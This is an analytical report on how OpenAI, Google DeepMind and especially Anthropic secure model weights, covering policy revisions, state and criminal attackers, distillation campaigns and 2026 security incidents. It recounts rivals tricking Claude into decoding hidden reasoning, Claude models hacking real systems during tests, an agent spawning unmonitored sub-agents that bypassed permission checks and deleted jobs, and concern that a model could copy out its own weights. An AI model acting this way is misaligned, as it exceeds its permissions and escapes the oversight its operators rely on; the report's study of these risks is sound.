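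The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, lists practices required for any model with "High" capability, meaning one that significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. They include limits on access, multifactor login, continuous monitoring, simulated attacks and outside audits. Many of them resemble Anthropic's controls. But OpenAI names no class of attacker, so nobody can say how much security is enough, and a critic like Habryka would have no promise to hold the company to.

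| | Attackers covered | What can loosen the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 as of May 2025 | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, basic insiders, untargeted state attacks | Anthropic could amend the policy, as it did that month |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups at 2+, most state operations at SL4 | Google may judge a lower level adequate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | External and internal adversaries, with no level of skill specified | Leadership makes the final decision and may accept remaining risk |

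For most dangerous models, Google and Anthropic set out to stop roughly the same attackers. Neither promised to stop operations by a state that specifically targets it, but their reasons differed. Anthropic argued in 2024 that its models would not add much to what such states could already do. Google admits that a model skilled at cyberattacks might interest well-resourced states, but thinks that defenders could also use AI and that stronger security would hold back innovation too much. Google is more candid, because it openly weighs the risk of theft against the innovation lost by preventing it.

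Google's terms are also easier to avoid. The levels are recommendations, and the company may proceed without reaching them if it judges its security adequate, for example because its protections match those other companies apply to similar models. If every company reasoned this way, they could all end up following the standard of the weakest. Google adds that the whole industry must adopt SL4. A reviewer welcomed the stronger 2+ level but concluded in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the company still relied on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

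OpenAI allows itself a similar adjustment if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must announce the change publicly and remain more protective than that developer. Its chief executive or a delegate makes the final call on day-to-day decisions and can act without the internal Safety Advisory Group, although the board may reverse those decisions.

These policies are no longer purely voluntary, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy that law and the European Union's code of practice. The protections it lists include encryption, approval by more than one person, and outgoing traffic restricted by default. Developers still choose most of the wording, so vague promises remain hard to enforce.

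In the summer of 2026, OpenAI showed that its framework could at least slow the company down. Its agents had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation, and early tests suggested that a new model, Astra, might have "Critical" hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer while it isolated its research systems more strictly. The main worry was what the models might do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists hostile users and a model acting without permission as two routes to severe harm. Theft of the weights would be another, and some of the new barriers inside OpenAI's network should make that harder too.

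### The evidence on state attackers

Dario Amodei has warned about espionage for some time. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, he said that some of the industry's secrets were "a few lines of code" worth $100 million. He said he was sure that people were trying to steal them and that they might be succeeding. He singled out China but did not describe a particular theft.

Amodei was talking about algorithmic secrets, the methods for training a better model, which are a different problem from weights. Egress bandwidth control can slow the theft of a large file, but it can't stop an employee from leaving with an idea. Anthropic's best protection is to limit who learns the details, as it promised in the first RSP. A rival that obtains a training method still needs the computers, data and staff to use it.

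In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies from using Claude if they are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from unsupported regions such as China, even if the companies are based elsewhere. Anthropic argued that the Chinese authorities could force such firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that the firms could use Claude to improve competing models. The rule closes a legal route to Claude through subsidiaries abroad, but it does not strengthen the defences around the weights.

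Chinese laboratories found ways around such limits. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had disrupted distillation campaigns by seven of them since February. In distillation, developers train one model to imitate another's answers. The laboratories reached Claude through resellers and thousands of fake accounts. The biggest campaign, by Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day.

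Moonshot and DeepSeek also got past a technical safeguard. Claude returns a coded reference instead of its full reasoning, because a rival could learn a great deal from the reasoning. Anthropic's system can later use the reference to look the reasoning up. The two laboratories saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. The loss is serious and shows how much rivals want Claude's abilities. But the laboratories were training their own models on Claude's output, which did not require access to the weights, so even perfect security around the weights file would not have prevented it. Both are companies, and Anthropic's account does not establish that the Chinese government directed their campaigns.

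The evidence that states misuse Claude is much stronger. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in attacks on about 30 organizations, and had broken into a few of them. The September 2026 report describes a Russian operator whose methods fit earlier public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a state espionage group. The operator planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organizations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software detected one of the operator's malicious programs, AI agents rewrote it until the software no longer detected it.

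Parts of this campaign closely resemble what a theft of weights would require. The operator stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built. To reach people connected with Ukraine, the operator broke into at least three hotel Wi-Fi suppliers and used them to send malware to guests. An attacker interested in Claude could likewise target one of Anthropic's suppliers, which is part of what worried Habryka about cloud hosts.

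Still, in these cases state groups used, or appeared to use, Claude to steal from others. The cases show that such groups steal valuable technology from private companies, and it would be strange if they had no interest in the weights of a leading model. They don't prove that any state has tried to steal Claude's weights. Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team finds its cases by studying misuse of Claude, so its reports might miss a spy agency that attacked the company without using Claude. Evidence of an attempt would more likely come from the Security team's logs or a government investigation.

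The September report matters more immediately for the ASL-3 standard, which sorted attackers by type and assumed that criminals were weaker than states. Anthropic now writes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals. Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters used a single stolen developer token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case they stole more than a terabyte of data, close to the size of a large model's weights. Anthropic's promise to stop criminals like these has become harder to keep.

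## From a fixed standard to public goals, February to December 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the RSP as version 3 and stopped promising a fixed security standard for each new level of ability. For each dangerous ability, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors and, separately, what it thinks every leading developer should do. Anthropic wrote of these industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

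### What version 3 changed

The change was small for the models Anthropic already had. Anthropic promised to keep the ASL-3 protections, or better ones, on any model that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. It still calls those protections ASL-3 but no longer defines higher levels.

The bigger change concerns stronger models. Under version 2.2, a model that dramatically accelerated AI research would have needed the ASL-4 Security Standard, which Anthropic had never written. Version 3 recommends that every developer of such a model have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", a level that should stop most standard operations by states. It makes a similar recommendation for models that could help a well-funded team develop new biological weapons. Anthropic's list of its own measures for automated research includes experimental security projects and closer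 monitoring of its AI development, but does not include a commitment to stop any particular class of attacker.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. When it announced version 3, it argued that one company cannot defend against states by itself, which fits RAND's view that the highest security level would probably require help from national security agencies. In the policy, Anthropic also described a collective action problem in which the developers with the weakest protections set the pace if a careful developer pauses while others carry on.

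The second argument applies to weight security only when several companies have similar models. A thief can then rob the company with the worst defences, and SL4 at Anthropic alone would do little to stop the thief from getting the ability. If Claude is clearly ahead, the thief has no substitute and Anthropic's own defences matter much more. An appendix to the policy covers this case. If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development until it can argue strongly that the risk is under control. If all competitors with such models have strong protections, it promises to match them. Both promises depend on Anthropic knowing a good deal about other companies' unpublished work.

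Goals also bind Anthropic less than requirements do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Version 3 requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals, but Anthropic calls these "not hard commitments". If it misses one, it must report the miss in its next Risk Report, the company-wide assessment due every three to six months, but it can otherwise continue. The old rules were less firm than they looked. Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 standard eight days before activating it, though it had to change the policy publicly to do so.

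In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he takes such documents seriously but no longer literally. If a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the company to rewrite the threshold or find another way around it. He would prefer companies to honour the original threshold even then, because "that is what commitments are for".

Anthropic has revised version 3 four times, most recently in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July. Two of the revisions changed the threshold for automated research. In February Anthropic still used the old test of two years' progress in one year. Under version 3.4, the threshold applies if Anthropic concludes that its models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. The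 threshold does not apply if AI only keeps progress from slowing down.

Version 3.4 also tightened security inside the company. Anthropic must now show the complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. The others get a version with a few parts removed.

### Requests for government help

Anthropic had asked for government help against state attackers well before version 3. In March 2025, its recommendations to the White House for a national AI plan proposed classified and unclassified channels for AI companies and intelligence agencies to share information about threats. They also asked for faster security clearances for company staff and new security standards for AI infrastructure. The channels and clearances would help because an intelligence agency that knows a foreign state is preparing to attack a company may be unable to warn employees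 who lack a clearance.

The company then supported rules that would also apply to its competitors. In July 2025 it said it would sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires a company to state which attackers, including insiders, its security is meant to stop. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed California's Senate Bill 53, although it would have preferred a federal law. The California bill requires a large developer's published framework to cover how the developer protects unreleased weights.

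Anthropic (2026) went further in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a proposal for federal law published that June. Large developers would have to run a security programme that covers weights, training systems and insiders, test it with simulated attacks, and tell a government agency what kinds of weakness they found. They would also get official channels for reporting distillation. They would have to report any theft of weights within 15 days. California's law requires a report of stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, so a company might not have to report a spy agency's theft of its best model under that provision.

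Such a law would ease the competitive problem, because every large developer would bear the cost of better security. It would not by itself enable any of them to stop a state. The security provisions do not mention SL4 or any other RAND level and only require protection "scaled to the consequences of compromise". Anthropic's own policy therefore recommended a specific level of security to the industry, but Anthropic did not ask Congress to require it.

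### Weight security in the two Risk Reports

An appendix to Anthropic's first *Risk Report*, published in February 2026, kept the old ASL-3 exclusions for targeted state attacks, the strongest non-state groups and sophisticated insiders. In 2025 the company had justified excluding sophisticated insiders by arguing that they added little to the risk. In 2026 it gave the more candid and more worrying explanation that defending against them and the most capable states would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

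Anthropic listed ten notable controls, including the access approvals, software allowlists and bandwidth limits it had described in 2025. Some of the others guard against stolen logins. Only approved company devices can log in to systems that hold weights, privileged cloud users must log in again every hour, and sensitive systems reject commands from unapproved network locations even if the login is valid. Another stops staff from saving weights in cloud storage outside the protected area. The report also shows that Anthropic did not monitor use of Claude Gov on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds.

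The second Risk Report came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's guide to the 186-page document, lists the same ten controls and the same kinds of attacker as out of scope. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop sophisticated insiders and the most capable states. It also withheld caveats on six of the ten controls, up from one in February. Secrecy about weak points is reasonable, but it makes the controls harder for outsiders to judge. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the complete report but did not, as Mowshowitz noted.

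Anthropic gave three reasons why the weights would become harder to protect. First, it was adding computers from several suppliers whose security varied. Second, its models were improving faster than its defences, so they would attract more skilled thieves. Third, other ways of getting Claude's abilities were becoming harder. A rival that can cheaply train its own model on Claude's answers, which is called distillation, has little need to steal the weights. Theft becomes more attractive as Anthropic checks its customers more carefully and makes distillation harder.

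A theft would also give the rival more than distillation would, because the weights are the model itself and distillation produces only an imitation. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic sells to the public, has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected partners can use because of its hacking ability. The main difference is that Fable 5 has broader filters to block dangerous requests. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would get Mythos 5 and could run it without any filters.

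So far the change in incentives is mostly a forecast. By August Anthropic was hiding most of Claude's reasoning behind summaries. On Fable 5 it also had a smaller model paraphrase many of the notes Claude writes between steps of a task. Test models that Anthropic trained on transcripts with these defences gained clearly less skill at coding and hacking, though the results for biology were mixed. But Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against someone trying to get around them. The scale of Alibaba's campaign suggests that distillation was still much easier than stealing weights.

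### The Roadmap's goals and dates

By early April Anthropic had decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Mythos was good enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that the company was using more AI agents than its existing controls could handle. The Security team led a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

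During this effort Anthropic cut the number of people and programs with standing access to weights and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Limiting standing access also lowers the risk from sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic had not promised to stop under the ASL-3 standard.

The April effort also delayed one of the Roadmap's more ambitious goals. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of old Roadmap entries, lists the original dates, and the current Roadmap, last updated on 19 October, gives the results.

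| Goal | First target | Result by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose long-term security projects | 1 April 2026 | Chose two |
| Study isolated research environments | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then built a prototype |
| Prototype inference verification | 30 September 2026 | Built and tried on live traffic |
| Keep central records of all critical AI development and search them with AI | 1 January 2027 | Still open |
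| Harden internal systems broadly | 1 July 2027 | Still open, with data centres added |

An isolated research environment is a set of computers cut off from outside networks, except for a few tightly controlled connections for remote workers. It would make theft much harder, but researchers would lose easy access to the software, data and colleagues they rely on. On 5 May Anthropic postponed the study to put more people on broad hardening. It also said it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible in the next one or two years, when powerful AI might arrive.

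By October, Anthropic was more hopeful about isolation. It had built prototype environments, run realistic work in them to measure how much productivity it would lose, and listed the controls it would need. It planned to move systems that run finished models into isolated environments "in the near future". But it had done little of the corresponding physical security work, so the prototypes tested how much isolation would hinder work more than how secure it would be. Anthropic has not said when it might isolate training, which involves far more people and changing code.

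Inference verification checks that an answer comes from a particular set of weights. Its main purpose is to catch an attacker who secretly replaces or alters a model, which someone who only copies the weights doesn't need to do. It might also help against theft, because an intruder who hid pieces of the weights in Claude's answers would have to change those answers, and a good check could detect the difference. Anthropic's prototype works on live traffic, and the company now signs all its internal model output. The signatures have revealed one harmless glitch so far.

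Anthropic also considered but did not choose a project to study whether it could keep weights encrypted in memory throughout a model's development. The project would have extended its 2025 work on confidential inference.

The hardening goal matters most for the near future. Anthropic aims to complete a "strong majority" of an unpublished list of improvements to protect its weights and training systems by 1 July 2027. In October it added physical security and the security of its servers' basic hardware and software, because it was building more of its own data centres.

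That date may be too late. In the same Roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that its AI could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams "as soon as early 2027". It recommends that the whole industry meet SL4 for models with this ability. Anthropic expects to have met most of its Roadmap goals by then, but the examples it gives do not include the hardening work. If both dates hold, it would have such a model for several months before finishing even a strong majority of the improvements. It has not said that completing all of them would amount to SL4.

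### The incidents of 2026

Several security failures became public during the year, and none of them involved the theft of weights. In April contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. For about two weeks they could use models including Claude Mythos Preview, which was not available to the public. Anthropic disabled the key within 90 minutes of learning about it. Someone with an API key can send a model questions but cannot copy it, so the weights were not directly at risk. As with the contractor's mistake of January 2024, the weak point was outside the company.

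More serious incidents occurred during tests of Claude's hacking ability. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems three times, and by September it had disclosed a fourth break-in. The testers had switched off the usual safeguards and told the models they were in a simulation, but an outside company had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. In one case Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. According to a letter from the Office of Representative Casar, a member of Congress, the earliest incident happened in April and nobody noticed it for about three months. Anthropic began searching its records only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

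Separately, Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access for its own tests and found that Mythos 5 attacked real targets in some runs.

Anthropic called the incidents a failure of operational security and said it had mostly relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It argued that its internal security was not to blame, since the environment belonged to someone else and the models did not have to break out of anything. That is fair as far as the weights are concerned, but Anthropic had arranged for the tests, and its April hardening effort had not covered this kind of work. Anthropic paused the tests, added a monitor that can stop a model in real time, and asked outside testers to follow stricter rules.

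*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Automatic monitoring did not cover any of these agents. Staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared, and an agent that copied something would not have left such an obvious sign. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

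In all of these cases Anthropic was slow to notice the problem or noticed it by accident. This matters for the weights because bandwidth limits depend on detecting a theft quickly. The systems that hold weights probably get closer attention than a contractor's platform or an outside test, so the incidents do not prove that Anthropic would miss a thief there. They are a good argument for the Roadmap's plan to record and search all critical development work by 1 January 2027.

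They also make AI models themselves a more plausible threat to the weights. Anthropic now says it must guard against its own models hacking their way out of its systems. Mowshowitz was unconvinced that the company could reliably stop a future model from copying its own weights to an outside computer.

### The delayed training run

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He said the main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. No incident prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the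 delay does not affect the models customers already use. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

Improving security before training starts makes sense because a company saves copies of the weights throughout a training run, and the later copies can be nearly as valuable as the finished model. If Anthropic waited until release to improve security, a thief would have months to steal these copies.

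Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a Chinese laboratory stole the weights of Anthropic's best model, the theft could erase a lead of 26 to 52 weeks at once. By a rough estimate that counts only that lead, a six-week delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such a theft by at least 12 to 23 percentage points. That is a lot to expect from six weeks of security work, although the estimate leaves out gains in alignment and the harm other thieves could do.

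The decision is also evidence about whether version 3 can restrain the company. Amodei presented the delay as voluntary and did not say the RSP required it. It shows that Anthropic will sometimes accept a significant delay for security without a fixed standard. But he did not explain what the higher standard was when he announced the delay, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic will have met it when training begins in January.

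Critics mostly welcomed the delay and asked for more. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) called the essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible so that governments can negotiate that agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

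StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader asked whether it was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and be about to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake delay. A third thought better weight security was long overdue, and that the case for it was growing as Chinese companies found Claude harder to distill. The independent evaluators Anthropic has begun to embed in the company may eventually give outsiders a better answer. Amodei plans to give the evaluators employee-like access, which could let them check when the training run starts and what security work came before it.
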